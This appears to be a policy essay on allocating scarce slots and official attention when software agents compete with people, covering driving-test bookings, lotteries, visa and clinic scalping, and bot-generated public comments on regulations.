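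These rules treat a learner's own agent much like a reseller's bot. If she asks an agent to watch for a cancellation near her home, its searches break the terms, and she could lose her online access. It is unclear whether an agent's maker counts as a third party under the booking law. The ban is easy to understand and protects learners who have no such software. But it also rules out help for learners who work long shifts or struggle with the site. A learner with an undetected agent still has an advantage over one who obeys the ban.

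A draw would suit the DVSA well. Learners already give their licence number to book, so limiting each person to one entry would require almost no extra personal data. Suppose a test centre has 20 cancellations a week and 400 learners who want an earlier date. Each has a 5% chance in any week, and a learner who stays in the draw for ten weeks has about a 40% chance of getting one. Her chance is the same whether she enters by phone, on the website or through an agent.

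In March 2025, the American embassy in India cancelled about 2,000 visa appointments that it said bots had made and suspended the accounts behind them. Cancelling appointments frees the slots, but scalpers have a reason to return as long as the next free slot goes to whoever books fastest.

A clinic should sort patients by urgency first and draw lots only among those with similar needs. Drawing lots would stop scalpers, who in Chinese hospitals have resold registration tickets to see particular doctors for up to 50 times the official price. But lots alone could give the only appointment to someone with a sore knee ahead of someone with chest pain. A duty to yield works badly here because it ranks patients by how they reached the website, and the sickest may well be the ones who asked an agent or a relative to book for them.

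### Floods of public comments

Officials' attention is scarce too. American agencies must invite public comments before adopting most regulations, and anyone may send one. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them with a bot. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. People who later tried to tell them from genuine comments did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency that the comments were his, and it set them aside.

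The largest known flood of fake comments came in a 2017 dispute over internet regulation. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A single college student had sent 7.7 million of them under invented names, using simple software rather than a language model. Sending comments in bulk was therefore already easy. The main change with agents is that a language model makes each comment look different, so officials can no longer find the copies by searching for repeated text.

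Officials can't read people's comments first if they can't tell which ones people wrote. Limiting each person to one comment would work, but commenters would have to prove who they are, and some, such as an employee writing about her company's safety record, have good reasons not to. An agency can avoid most of the problem because its job is to answer arguments rather than count votes. A thousand comments that make the same point need only one answer, whoever or whatever wrote them.
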